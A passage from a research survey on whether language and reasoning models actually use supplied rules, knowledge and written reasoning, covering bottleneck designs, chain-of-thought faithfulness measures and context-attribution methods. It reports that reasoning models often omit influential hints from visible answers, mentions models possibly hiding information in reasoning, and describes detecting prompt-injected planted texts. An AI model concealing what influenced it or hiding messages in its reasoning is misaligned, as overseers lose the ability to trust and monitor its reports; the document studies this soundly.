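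When Di Francesco and colleagues removed the text and then replaced each vector with the average one, the score changed by at most about one point, so the text wasn't simply making a useful vector redundant. The result varies somewhat between models. With the language model Qwen2.5-3B, using the wrong graph's vector on ExplaGraphs lowered the score by 4.5 points.

Setting the vector to zero lowered performance by at least 59 points, even though its content hardly mattered, because the language model had come to depend on having some vector of that kind in its input. A large drop after removing an input therefore doesn't show that the model used the information in it. This is a good reason to swap knowledge rather than delete it when testing models, including MHKA.

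Other recent work finds that language models gain little from graph networks. In *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?*, Petkar and colleagues (2025) wrote questions about invented underground railways, such as which route is shortest using only air-conditioned lines. Models with a graph network did no better than models given the graph as text and a trained prompt. *When Structure Doesn't Help* (2025) reports a similar result for molecules, where a small language encoder reading descriptions of atoms was enough.

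Facts written as text affect the answers of current models, mostly in a sensible way. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave language models 50 facts per question and scored their answers from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the correct ones. Replacing all the unneeded facts with facts from an unrelated question changed the score by only 0.003. Replacing the whole set lowered the score from 0.627 to 0.231 when the models could also use their own knowledge. Nearly all of the remaining score came from questions the models could answer without any facts.

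A person would also ignore irrelevant facts and do worse without the relevant ones. But many of these questions ask for a name or place that appears in the supplied facts, so finding it may take little reasoning. *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA* (2026) likewise finds that the accuracy of graph-based question answerers closely follows whether the part of the graph they retrieve contains the answer (rank correlation 0.91).

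### Why editing MHKA's rules changed so many answers

MHKA looks far more sensitive than MHGRN, since altering some of its relevant rules changed about 65 of 100 answers. This may be because MHKA processes its rules as phrases, so changing "happy" to "sad" changes the words that the model matches or reasons with. In MHGRN, a fact is a link between two concept vectors, and all the links are combined into a single vector for the whole graph, where one false fact may have little effect. The results for G-Retriever support this explanation, though Llama had been trained on huge amounts of text before it was given any graph vectors, and MHKA's rule encoder had no such pretraining.

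Paul and Frank's edits also differed in kind, because they changed what a person feels or wants, while relation replacement changes only the link between two concepts. A model that matched "print" with "handwritten" would give the same answer whether the relation was "antonym" or "not desires". The closest equivalent for MHKA would be to change only the relation type in Larry's rule, and this has not been tested.

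Much of the contrast, however, comes from which questions were used and how the results were counted. Paul and Frank used 100 questions that RoBERTa had answered wrongly, many of them probably close decisions, whereas Raman and colleagues used whole test sets. On its whole development set, MHKA lost nearly all of its advantage without six of its relation types. MHGRN lost all of its advantage on CommonsenseQA, so on that dataset the two models look rather similar.

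As with MHKA, Raman and colleagues report accuracy but not how many answers changed. The net loss of two questions on OpenBookQA could include many changes in both directions, which could mean that the model was sensitive to the graph in some haphazard way. The claim that true facts produced the six-point gain would still fail, because the gain remained after those facts were gone.

A fair comparison would use the same facts and questions for both designs. One could write ConceptNet's facts as short sentences, train MHKA on them in place of COMET's rules, and train MHGRN on the original graph. One could then swap the same relations and rewire the same concepts for both models, and record every answer to a random sample of CommonsenseQA questions before and after the edits. If only MHKA changed its answers in the direction of the edited facts, that would be good evidence that written rules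 are easier for a model to use, not just easier for people to read.

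## Can a model be built so that its answer has to pass through the rules?

MHKA and the knowledge-graph models can all answer from the text alone, so it takes a lot of editing to find out whether they rely on their knowledge. Another approach is to build a model with a bottleneck, so that it computes its answer only from rules it has selected or written out. If nothing else can affect the answer, those rules are more likely to be what the model relied on than the rules with the highest attention weights.

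A bottleneck can fail in two ways. Information from the story may still reach the answer by another route, as it does through MHKA's residual path. Or the part of the model that picks the rules may already have determined the answer. Suppose one program reads Dotty's story, picks the phone call because "friends" is associated with "better", and then writes "Dotty calls friends, so Dotty feels happy". A second program receives only that sentence and answers from it. The answer depends entirely on the rule, but the real reason for the choice is the word match in the first program.

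### COINS: rules and sentences in turn

Paul and Frank (2021), in *COINS*, moved from choosing an explanation to writing one. Their model receives the first two sentences and the last sentence of a five-sentence story and has to write the third and fourth. One copy of GPT-2 writes rules in the style of GLUCOSE, the collection of rules tied to particular stories, and another writes sentences. They work in a loop:

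1. The rule writer reads the incomplete story and generates rules about the effects of the latest sentence before the gap.
2. It generates rules about the causes of the story's final sentence.
3. The sentence writer reads these rules and the incomplete story, and writes the next sentence.
4. The program adds the new sentence to the story and returns to the first step.

In one example, Ken hits a tree on his way home in the snow, and one generated rule is that driving on ice made his tires lose traction. Because a reader can see which rules came before each new sentence, the rules are easier to follow than in MHKA's single list.

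To see what the rules contribute, Paul and Frank changed the sentence writer's input after training. General rules refer to "someone", while specific ones name the characters and paraphrase events. The scores are BLEU-1, which compares single words.

| Input to the sentence writer | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|
| Story and general rules | 22.82 |
| Story without its ending, and general rules | 21.50 |
| Story without its ending, no rules | 15.12 |
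| Specific rules only | 15.65 |
| General rules only | 10.65 |

When the ending is missing, rules add 6.38 points, so the sentence writer does use them, but perhaps not as common sense. (The paper gives 5.85, which is the difference from the row with specific rules only.) Half of the rules concern the causes of the ending, so they reveal much of the ending that the experiment was supposed to hide. The table also lacks the most useful comparison, the whole story without rules.

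The sentence writer can also follow its rules closely. When the rules came from a model that had read the complete story, including the sentences COINS was supposed to write, specific rules raised BLEU-1 to 30.75. Completions written by people scored 24.53. The rules presumably paraphrased the missing sentences, and the sentence writer copied them.

COINS can bypass its rules because its sentence writer always receives the story as well. In a manual check of the general rules for 50 stories, the majority of three annotators found relevant rules in 36% of cases for effects and 34% for causes (Fleiss' κ = 0.45). Yet when annotators compared whole completions, they found COINS more coherent than the baseline with the best BLEU score in 50.5% of cases and less coherent in 19.0%. It would be hard to write such coherent stories from mostly irrelevant rules alone, so the sentence writer probably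 relies on the story when the rules are poor. This helps the stories but makes the rules less trustworthy as explanations.

### RExC: selecting rules before answering

*Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (Majumder, Camburu and colleagues, 2022) presents RExC, a model that selects knowledge instead of only weighting it. RExC picks the important words in a question and passes them to a version of COMET, which generates many short pieces of knowledge. RExC keeps a few of these, writes an explanation from them, and then predicts the answer. For a question about boredom at home, it picks the words "boredom", "house" and "music", keeps the facts that music alleviates boredom and that people listen to music at home, and answers "listen to music".

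RExC gives each piece of knowledge a selector between 0 and 1. Unlike a softmax weight, a selector can be exactly 0, in which case the piece contributes nothing to the later steps. Training adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the selectors, so RExC learns to keep few pieces. But its final classifier receives the question as well as the explanation, so RExC has a bypass too.

Majumder and colleagues tested the selected knowledge in two ways, retraining the model each time. On COSe, a set of commonsense questions, removing the selected pieces lowered accuracy by 36 points, compared with 14 for removing random pieces. Keeping only the selected pieces lowered it by 8 points, compared with 43 for keeping only random pieces. Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar input that affects the MHKA experiments, but it measures how informative the selected pieces are for a new model, which may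 differ from how the original model used them.

The 36-point loss is also hard to reconcile with the 80.8% that a version of RExC without word selection or added knowledge scores on COSe, only 2.8 points below the full model. Removing a few pieces of knowledge can hardly lower accuracy more than removing all of it, unless the test also withheld the question. If it did, the 8-point loss is a rough estimate of how much accuracy a true bottleneck would lose.

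Even that estimate may be too favourable, because the selection of facts can reveal the answer. Both facts in the boredom example are about music, and only one answer option mentions music. A classifier given only these facts could pick the music option without inferring that music relieves boredom.

One version of the model learned only from correct answers, without human explanations, and the knowledge it selected served as its explanation. Raters said this knowledge fully justified the answer in 73.2% of the COSe cases they saw, compared with 53.9% for an earlier model trained on human explanations. The raters saw only correct answers, and their judgments are evidence that the explanations were plausible, not that they reflected how the model reached its answers.

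### Braid: rules chained into a proof

Requiring a logical proof makes it much harder for a model to reach an answer without using the rules. *Braid* (Kalyanpur, Breloff and Ferrucci, 2022) describes a system that answers questions by constructing proofs. In one children's story, Zoey buys a mint plant and puts it near a sunny window, and the question is why she puts it there. A parser first turns each sentence into logical statements, for example that a putting event occurred, that Zoey did it, and that the plant ended up near the window. Braid then works backwards from the question. It looks for a rule whose conclusion matches the statement it is trying to prove, tries to prove that rule's conditions in the same way, and stops when it reaches facts from the story.

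When a rule is missing, a language model trained on GLUCOSE writes one and gives it a score. The proof about Zoey uses three such rules:

- Someone who has a plant wants it to be healthy (0.8).
- A plant in contact with light becomes healthy (0.65).
- A plant near a window that is in contact with light is in contact with light too (0.7).

A separate program matches "place" in the question with "put" in the story (0.9). Braid ranks proofs by the product of their steps' scores, which here is 0.8 × 0.65 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.33, before counting any doubt about the parsed facts. Long proofs therefore score low even when every step is fairly likely.

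A reader can check every rule, fact and match in this proof. Deleting the rule about light breaks the proof, and Braid must then find another proof or fail. This is a much stronger guarantee than MHKA offers, but it doesn't extend to the neural parts. The rule writer is given both the story and the statement Braid is trying to prove, so it can produce a rule tailored to that statement, and a reader can't tell why that rule scored 0.65.

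A single error in turning text into logic can make a proof fail, because the proof needs all its facts. If the parser misses that the plant ended up near the window, the system can't prove that the plant gets sunlight. If a proof needs five parsed statements and each is right 90% of the time, all five are right only 59% of the time. The generated rules are also text, so they have to be parsed too. Braid reduces the risk by keeping several scored readings of each sentence, but Kalyanpur and colleagues don't report how many questions it fails because of parsing errors. Braid answered 60% of 50 questions about ten stories correctly, compared with 38% for the best existing systems.

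Braid also scored 89.88% on 1,871 *Story Cloze* questions, compared with 86.15% for a language model trained to pick endings directly. Parsing didn't visibly lower the score here, since a version using parsed sentences scored 87.76% and one using plain text scored 87.17%.

However, these proofs explain much less than the one about Zoey. One neural classifier assigns the story to one of 19 situations, such as a pleasant surprise, and another scores each ending given the situation and the whole story. The second classifier can score the ending from the text alone, without using the situation. Several situations also differ mainly in mood, so the system could do well by matching happy stories with happy endings.

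### Rules the model writes for itself

A single language model can also write a rule and then answer from it. In *Crystal*, Liu, Pasunuru and colleagues (2023) trained the language model T5 to do this. Asked what comes from cows, it writes "Cows produce milk" and then, reading the question and this statement together, chooses "nutritious fluid". During training, each statement earns the reward

r = ½ [tanh(margin with the statement) − tanh(margin without it)],

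where the margin is the correct option's score minus the best wrong option's score. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A statement that moves the margin from −1 to +1 earns about 0.76.

The reward compares the model's scores with and without the statement, so it includes a small test of whether the model relies on the statement. Liu and colleagues also left out training on answering the question directly, to give the model less opportunity to learn a shortcut. In a trial with the smallest model, adding such training lowered average accuracy by 0.8 points.

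Crystal beat models trained to answer directly by 1.7 to 2.5 points on the ten datasets it was trained on. On αNLI, which it had not been trained on, the two smaller versions gained 1.6 and 2.4 points, but the largest scored 82.64%, slightly below the 82.83% of its direct-answer counterpart. The benefit of written knowledge seems to depend on what the model has already learned.

A statement can earn the reward by helping the model answer, even if it isn't a reason for the answer. Three experts looked at 100 examples, with an agreement of κ = 0.53. In their judgment, 34% of the statements supported the answer in a non-trivial way and 19% paraphrased the question and answer. The other 47% were related but supported no option, repeated the question, were unrelated, or contradicted the answer. Liu and colleagues describe interpretability as good in the majority of cases, but 34% is a majority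 only if the paraphrases or the related statements that supported no option are added to it. The model also sometimes writes a good statement and then gives an answer that doesn't follow from it. In one example, it correctly writes that an anemometer measures wind speed and direction, and then answers "air pressure".

Crystal can make that mistake because it still sees the question when it answers. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained a model that writes a limited amount of reasoning and then has to answer from that text alone, without seeing the question. Training raised accuracy from 19.6% to 57.1% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 36.1% to 79.9% on a set of science questions. On average, its accuracy was about three to four points below that of a version that could also see the question.

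Corrupting the reasoning did more damage in this version than in the one with a bypass, as expected if the answer depends on the text. A model might still hide information in the reasoning using a private code, but this is less likely because other models could use the same reasoning. The remaining weakness is that the model may choose an answer first and then write reasoning that leads to it.

### Measuring how much the written reasoning matters

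Most language models write out their reasoning, but their answers don't have to pass through it. Debjit Paul, who developed MHKA with Frank, later studied how much the answers depend on that reasoning. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) used causal mediation analysis to divide a question's effect on the answer into an indirect effect, which passes through the written reasoning, and a direct effect, which does not.

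One question is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and an altered version replaces Vulcan with Neptune. The indirect effect is the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, when the model is given the Vulcan question with the reasoning written for Neptune, which concludes that the gods are similar. The direct effect is the fall when the model is given the Neptune question with the reasoning written for Vulcan.

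| Task | ChatGPT, indirect | ChatGPT, direct | GPT-4, indirect | GPT-4, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions that need several facts (StrategyQA) | 15.3 | 9.1 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 56.3 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that language models don't reliably use their reasoning, and report that GPT-4 changes its answer only 30% of the time when given altered reasoning. The 30% matches the average of GPT-4's three indirect effects, which are net losses of accuracy. Answers that changed from wrong to right would reduce the net loss, as they did when MHKA's rules were edited, so GPT-4 may change its answer more than 30% of the time.

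A small indirect effect can also occur because the model corrects errors in the reasoning it is given. On the maths problems, GPT-4 often treated the substituted steps as mistakes and went on to write correct ones, as a careful person would. In those cases the supplied text did not determine the answer, but GPT-4's own reasoning may still have done so.

Their remedy, FRODO, trains one small model to write reasoning and another to follow it. The second model sees the same question with correct and with altered reasoning, and learns to give the answer that each supports. With a 3-billion-parameter model on StrategyQA, the indirect effect rose from 32.2 points with ordinary training on written reasoning to 39.9 with FRODO, and accuracy also improved. But a model that learns to follow altered reasoning to a wrong answer will presumably also follow a bad rule from COMET.

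The same analysis would suit MHKA. The experiments that removed and reversed its rules measured something like an indirect effect. Changing the story while keeping the old rules would measure the direct effect, which is how strongly the story influences the answer by itself.

### Do models report what influenced them?

Whether the answer depends on the written text is a separate question from whether the text mentions what the answer depended on. A model can pass one test and fail the other. For example, it might follow its written reasoning exactly but leave out that a user's opinion had prompted that reasoning.

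Researchers usually test this by adding a hint that changes the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a 2025 Anthropic study found that reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned some kinds of hint as rarely as 25% of the time.

Reasoning models write a long passage of thinking before the answer that a user normally sees, and newer results differ greatly between the two. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its thinking passages but in none of its visible answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. Someone who reads only the answers would almost always miss the hints' influence.

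The results also depend on how the reasoning is scored. In the same study, one automatic classifier classified 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful and another 82.6%. The gap was largest, at 43 percentage points, for hints that invite flattery. A ten-point difference between two models could therefore come entirely from the choice of classifier.

### Testing the tests

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that all existing measures of faithfulness are proxies. *CASE* (2026), for example, includes a test that replaces all the written reasoning with dots and counts how often the answer changes.

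Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, test such proxies by giving two copies of a model different false facts that lead to the same answer. In one copy the capital of France is Berlin, and in the other it is London. Both copies should answer that Paris is not the capital, but for different reasons. A good measure should rate the explanation about Berlin as more faithful to the first copy than the explanation about London, which random guessing would get right half the time.

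None of the measures beat guessing on all four tasks with both models. The dots test was correct in 82.4% of fact-checking cases with a Qwen model but only 28.0% with a Gemma model. The most reliable measure, which rewords part of the reasoning and lets the model continue from there, was significantly better than guessing in five of eight comparisons.

Some of the worst scores are less bad than they look, partly because Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as a failure. A measure that rates both explanations the same gets 0%, not 50%, which lowers the scores of measures that only give a yes or no. The yes-or-no version of the dots test scored 0.8%, while the graded version scored 82.4%. Instilling the false beliefs also didn't work well in the analogy task, so that task's labels are doubtful. The gap between the two versions of the dots test is a good reason to record MHKA's scores as well as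 its answers when a rule changes.

A measure of faithfulness can even rank models in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models whose relative faithfulness was known from how often they mention hints, and one of its measures ranked the less faithful model higher.

### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) trained models to name the word that mattered most to their answer. They found this word by hiding each word in turn and measuring how far the model's confidence fell. An explanation counted as faithful if hiding the named word changed the answer. On a sentiment task, a 7-billion-parameter model's share of faithful explanations rose from 12.0% to 30.0%.

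This still looks poor, but even the words used for training passed the test only 34.2% of the time. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model explains itself badly, because words can overlap in the same way as the rules about Dotty's mood.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to explain their answers faithfully. They inserted a word into a question, such as "secretly" in "Jordan secretly stayed late at the office", and checked whether the answer changed. The model received a reward if its explanation mentioned a word that changed the answer or omitted one that didn't. They measured the correlation between a word's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. For inserted words, the correlation reached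 0.536 with a Llama model and 0.404 with a Qwen model.

Models given ordinary supervised training learned to predict whether an inserted word had changed their answer, with correlations of about 0.55. But when asked to explain the answer, they often still wrote that the word had no effect, so predicting an influence and disclosing it seem to be separate skills.

The training didn't carry over well to other kinds of influence. The Llama model trained on inserted words reached only 0.178 when the influence was a user's stated opinion, and the Qwen model showed no transfer. Cheah and colleagues labelled the influential words before training and didn't update the labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the model's decisions shifting towards the old labels. They did not measure whether the training made the answers worse.

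These explanations come after the answer, and nothing in the design makes the answer depend on them. They could still be useful for MHKA if a model learned to name a rule only when removing it would change the answer.

### What each design guarantees and what it costs

The table compares the designs that put rules or written reasoning before the answer. The accuracy figures come from different tasks and comparisons, so they show only whether each design clearly reduced accuracy.

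| Design | What the design guarantees | What can bypass the rules or reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COINS | Rules exist before each sentence | The story | BLEU-1 of 22.8, against 16.7 for plain GPT-2 |
| RExC | Unselected knowledge contributes nothing | The question | Between 2.1 points below and 1.3 above the best models without explanations |
| Braid, full proofs | Every answer has a proof that a reader can check | Nothing, but neural models write and score the rules | 60% on 50 questions, against 38% for other systems |
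| Crystal | A statement exists before the answer | The question | 1.7 to 2.5 points above direct answering |
| FRODO | Training rewards following the reasoning | The question | About 5 points above ordinary training on reasoning, for the smallest model |
| Markovian training | The answer depends only on the written reasoning | Nothing | About 3 to 4 points below the version with a bypass |

The designs with a bypass mostly lose no accuracy, but they add knowledge or training that the comparison models lack, and they can bypass a bad rule. Their results therefore don't show that explanations come without a loss of accuracy. Markovian training comes closest to measuring the loss from the restriction itself, because the two versions differ mainly in whether the model can see the question when it answers. Losing a few points is acceptable where people need to check the answer, though it is more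 than the whole gain that MHKA got from its rules and extra layers on αNLI.

A bottleneck would probably reduce accuracy more for MHKA, because its rules come from COMET instead of being written for the question, and few of them are clearly relevant. One could retrain MHKA to score each hypothesis from a few selected rules, without the story. The selector should keep the same number of rules for both hypotheses, because otherwise it could indicate an answer by keeping rules for only one.

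## What can be checked when the rules are simply written into the prompt?

Most people who use a large language model can't retrain it or add a reasoning cell, but they can write rules into the prompt above a question. The model processes the rules, the story and the question as one sequence, so it has no separate part in which the story attends to the rules. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, has 32 layers of 32 heads, and in each of the 1,024 heads every token attends to itself and to the tokens before it. If the rules come first, the story's tokens attend to the rules, and the answer attends to both. The answer can therefore depend on a rule while giving it almost no attention, because the story's tokens already carry information from the rule.

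Removing rules is still possible, since it requires access only to the prompt and the answer's probability. But a large language model is trained on so much text that it has probably already learned most everyday rules, which makes the results harder to interpret.

### Rules the model already knows

Deleting a rule that the model already knows may leave the answer unchanged, just as deleting an irrelevant rule would. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) distinguish a passage's text from the knowledge it carries. Deleting the friendship rule removes its text from the prompt, but the model keeps whatever it learned during training about friends.

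If the answer stays the same when a rule is deleted from the prompt, that doesn't show that the model ignored the rule when it was there. The model may have used the written rule but also known it already, and so could give the same answer without it. Deletion can't distinguish reading from remembering here, but the model's internal vectors may help. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a small classifier to tell from these vectors whether a model had taken a name from a passage or from memory. The classifier reached an F1 of up to 0.96 on cases where only one of the two sources was available, so the score doesn't show how well it would work for a rule that the model both reads and already knows.

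Other text in the prompt can also affect how much a model uses its memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes a 2024 study of six models. When the prompt contained a passage, relevant or not, the models did not use an answer they had in memory in over 60% of cases. Deleting all the rules may therefore have a different effect from deleting only the friendship rule, because the model can answer from memory when the list is empty but may not when irrelevant rules remain.

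Tests are easiest to interpret when they use a rule the model can't have learned in training, such as "Dotty wears her grey scarf, so Dotty feels happy." If the model selects the hypothesis about the scarf only when this rule is in the prompt, the connection must have come from the prompt. For ordinary rules, it helps to record the answer's probability with no rules in the prompt. If that probability is already close to 100%, a supporting rule can't raise it much.

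### Deleting random sets of rules

Deleting rules one at a time misses overlapping ones. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete random sets instead. They mostly apply the method to the sentences of a document, but it works the same way for rules:

1. Run the model with all the rules and keep its answer.
2. Delete each rule with a probability of one half, and record how probable the original answer is given the rules that are left.
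3. Repeat this with new random sets, for example 32 times.
4. Convert each probability p to log(p / (1 − p)), which is called its logit.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the logit from which rules were present. Each rule's coefficient is its score.

In an invented example, the prompt contains the friendship rule, a food rule ("Dotty eats something bad, so Dotty feels sick") and a tiredness rule ("Dotty calls friends, so others feel tired"). The model chooses the phone call. Three rules have only eight subsets, so we can try them all.

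| Rules in the prompt | Probability of the phone call | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Friendship, food, tiredness | 0.943 | 2.8 |
| Friendship, food | 0.953 | 3.0 |
| Friendship, tiredness | 0.881 | 2.0 |
| Friendship | 0.900 | 2.2 |
| Food, tiredness | 0.731 | 1.0 |
| Food | 0.769 | 1.2 |
| Tiredness | 0.550 | 0.2 |
| None | 0.599 | 0.4 |

One formula fits every row:

logit = 0.4 + 1.8 × friendship + 0.8 × food − 0.2 × tiredness,

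where each rule counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. The friendship rule matters most, and the tiredness rule counts slightly against the phone call. The 0.4 is the support that remains without any rules, from the story and the model's own knowledge.

A single score can describe a rule's effect when the effect is measured on the logit rather than the probability. Deleting the tiredness rule raises the probability by one percentage point when the other two rules are present and by five points when they are absent, but it raises the logit by 0.2 in both cases.

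A list of 23 rules has over eight million possible subsets, so we have to use a random sample. In one of their examples, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed only 32 subsets for a text of 98 sentences. This was enough because an answer usually depends on a few sentences, and their fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large scores in a way that makes most of them exactly zero.

Suppose we replace the tiredness rule with a near copy of the friendship rule, "Dotty calls friends, so Dotty's mood improves". Suppose also that either rule alone adds 1.8 to the logit, and that both together add the same 1.8. Deleting them one at a time gives each a score of zero. The linear formula gives each 0.9, because each rule makes a difference only in the half of the sets that lack the other. This seems a fair way to share the credit.

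The method fails when there are many copies of a rule. Jordan's story has eight versions of "to have fun". If they were interchangeable, each would make a difference only when the other seven were missing, which happens in one of every 128 sets. Each would score about 0.014, and LASSO would probably reduce that to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also suspect that their formula fails when many sources contain the same information. With short rules, the problem is easy to fix by grouping the copies and deleting them together.

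They also point out that deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the next one, for example by changing whom "he" refers to. This is less of a problem for COMET's rules, which mostly name the person they are about and so can stand alone.

A high score means that a rule helped cause the answer, whether or not it supports it. If the model answers wrongly because it misread a rule, that rule should score high. The scores can therefore help catch mistakes. On two sets of 1,000 questions, Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether its own answers were right when it saw only the highest-scoring sources than when it saw the whole text.

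### How good are the scores?

Two measures are common. The top-k drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability when the k highest-scoring rules are removed:

log P(answer | all rules) − log P(answer | top k rules removed).

For k = 1, the invented example gives log 0.943 − log 0.731, or about 0.25. A method that wrongly ranked the tiredness rule first would get −0.01.

The linear datamodeling score covers all the rules. It is the rank correlation, across random sets of rules, between the sum of the rules' scores in each set and the measured probability of the answer. The scores 1.8, 0.8 and −0.2 give a perfect 1. Suppose the attention weights were instead 0.6 for friendship, 0.1 for food and 0.3 for tiredness. The right rule would still rank first, so the top-1 drop would be the same, but the linear datamodeling score over the eight sets would be only 0.76 because the weight for tiredness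 is too high.

With 32 deletions, ContextCite did at least as well as attention, gradients and word-meaning similarity on three datasets. Average attention came close with Llama-3-8B but did badly with Phi-3-mini. In a later comparison by Trinh and colleagues, ContextCite's linear datamodeling scores with a Llama model ranged from 0.87 to 0.97 on the same three datasets. Those scores are high, but ContextCite has an advantage on this measure because it is fitted to the same kind of data.

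Trinh and colleagues object that both measures work by removing rules, so neither can expose the problem of known rules. If the model already knows the friendship rule, deleting it from the prompt changes nothing. A method that scores the rule at zero predicts this correctly and gets full marks.

Researchers tested whether training a language model on a passage changes how much of its answer is attributed to that passage. They trained models further on a set of cybersecurity documents, then used 1,987 questions, each with six passages, three from those documents and three from documents left out of the training. Four attribution methods, including ContextCite, ranked the passages by their influence on the answer before and after the training. The two rankings agreed only weakly, scoring 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical and two random orderings of six passages would score a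 little over 0.3 on average.

They treat this as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its rank. But a method that measures reliance should change its scores when the model no longer needs a passage. Some of the change may also be noise, and they don't report how much the rankings change after training on unrelated documents.

The second test measured how well the scores separate passages the model already knew from new ones. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels are imperfect, since a passage from the training documents may contain nothing that the model learned or needed. Still, the result does not support interpreting a low score as a sign that the model already knew the rule.

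### Learning which attention heads to trust

Running the model 32 extra times for every question is expensive. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use attention weights to predict what those runs would show. Their method, AT2, scores a rule as

score = Σ θₕ × (attention from the answer to the rule in head h),

where the sum covers every head in every layer. The attention is added up over the rule's tokens and averaged over the answer's tokens. Each head has one coefficient, θₕ, which stays the same for every question.

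For example, suppose one head gives the friendship rule a weight of 0.2 and the tiredness rule 0.7, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.1. Averaging the heads gives both rules 0.4. If removal tests on other questions show that only the second head's weights track how much removing a rule changes the answer, the coefficients for the two heads might be 0 and 1, and the rules' scores would become 0.6 and 0.1.

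To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and ran the model with 32 random deletions for each, or 64,000 runs in all. They then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining sources correlated as closely as possible with the measured logits. Each model needs this fitting only once, and scoring a new answer then takes less than half as long as a single run.

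Averaging attention did poorly on Phi-3.5-Mini, while AT2 performed about as well as methods that make many deletions for every example. One question about a football report asked for the length of a player's shortest field goal. The head with the largest coefficient attended to the three field-goal distances, but average attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2 worked about as well when its coefficients came from general instructions instead of the task being tested.

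These results support much of what critics of attention argued in the 2019 debate. The weights alone don't show which heads to trust, and the only way to find out is to remove things and measure the effect. But once the heads have the right coefficients, their weights predict the effect of removal well, so attention does contain information about what the model relies on.

MHKA would be an easy case for AT2 because it has four heads in each of four layers, which leaves only 16 coefficients to learn. Learning them would also test whether MHKA's attention is informative at all. If no set of coefficients predicted the effect of deleting rules, there would be little point in showing the attention weights.

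AT2 may fail to distinguish rules that support the model's answer from rules that oppose it, which matters particularly when the model chooses between two hypotheses. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that a model attends to whatever is relevant to any likely answer, not only to the one it gives. While choosing the phone call, a model may attend to a rule in favour of the bad food as strongly as to the friendship rule, and with the same heads. AT2 would then give both rules similar positive scores. Random deletion would give them scores with opposite signs, because deleting the two rules would move the answer in opposite directions.

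Copies cause a problem for attention too, because they divide the weight between them. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding texts that an attacker has planted in a prompt to control the output. When several planted texts push the model towards the same output, the attention spreads over them and each one's weight falls. In the simplest case, m tokens have identical keys, and softmax gives them equal weights of at most 1/m. Ten copies of the friendship rule could therefore each look unimportant.

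Wang and colleagues' remedy, AttnTrace, resembles random deletion. They calculate attention scores on many random subsets of the texts, so that fewer copies share the attention, and average the results. They also use only the few tokens in each text that receive the most attention. These are often full stops, which they suspect collect information about the whole sentence. On one set of questions, 95% of the texts that AttnTrace picked out were planted ones, compared with 80% for an earlier method based on removal, and it took about 10 seconds instead of more than 100. Wang and colleagues report weaker results for AT2, possibly because the useful heads differ between tasks. However, planted texts are unusually easy to identify because they control the answer more completely than COMET's rules are likely to.

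### Explaining answers that use a graph

Some systems put facts from a knowledge graph, rather than sentences, into the prompt. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) explains their answers by removing a concept, a link or a whole path from the retrieved facts and checking whether the answer changes. *XGRAG* (Li, Bladinieres and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea and adds a way to evaluate the explanations.

XGRAG first builds a graph from a document, such as a fairy tale, and retrieves the part that bears on the question. It merges entities with similar names, such as "Watson" and "Dr. Watson". Then it changes one thing at a time: it removes an entity with all its links, removes a single triple, or replaces an entity's name with a synonym. After each change the language model answers again. The importance of the removed item is

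1 − similarity(original answer, new answer),

divided by the largest value for that question.

Because of the division, the top-ranked triple always gets an importance of 1, even if the answer hardly depended on it. This would happen, for example, if removing that triple changed the answer by 0.02 and no other removal changed it by more than 0.01. Softmax has a similar problem. The undivided values would be more informative. XGRAG also removes items one at a time, so it can miss facts that overlap.

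The table compares XGRAG with RAG-Ex, an earlier method that removes words or sentences from ordinary text. The last three columns give the overlap between the items each method ranks highest and those that count as relevant.

| Removed item | F1 | Top 10% | Top 30% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word (RAG-Ex) | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Sentence (RAG-Ex) | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Entity (XGRAG) | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
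| Triple (XGRAG) | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The paper's headline improvement of 14.81% is the relative rise in F1 from 0.54 for words to 0.62 for entities. Removing triples, the closest equivalent to if-then rules, does worse than removing sentences in the top 10% and the top 50%, and ties in the top 30%. This contradicts Li and colleagues' claim that their method does best on every measure at both levels.

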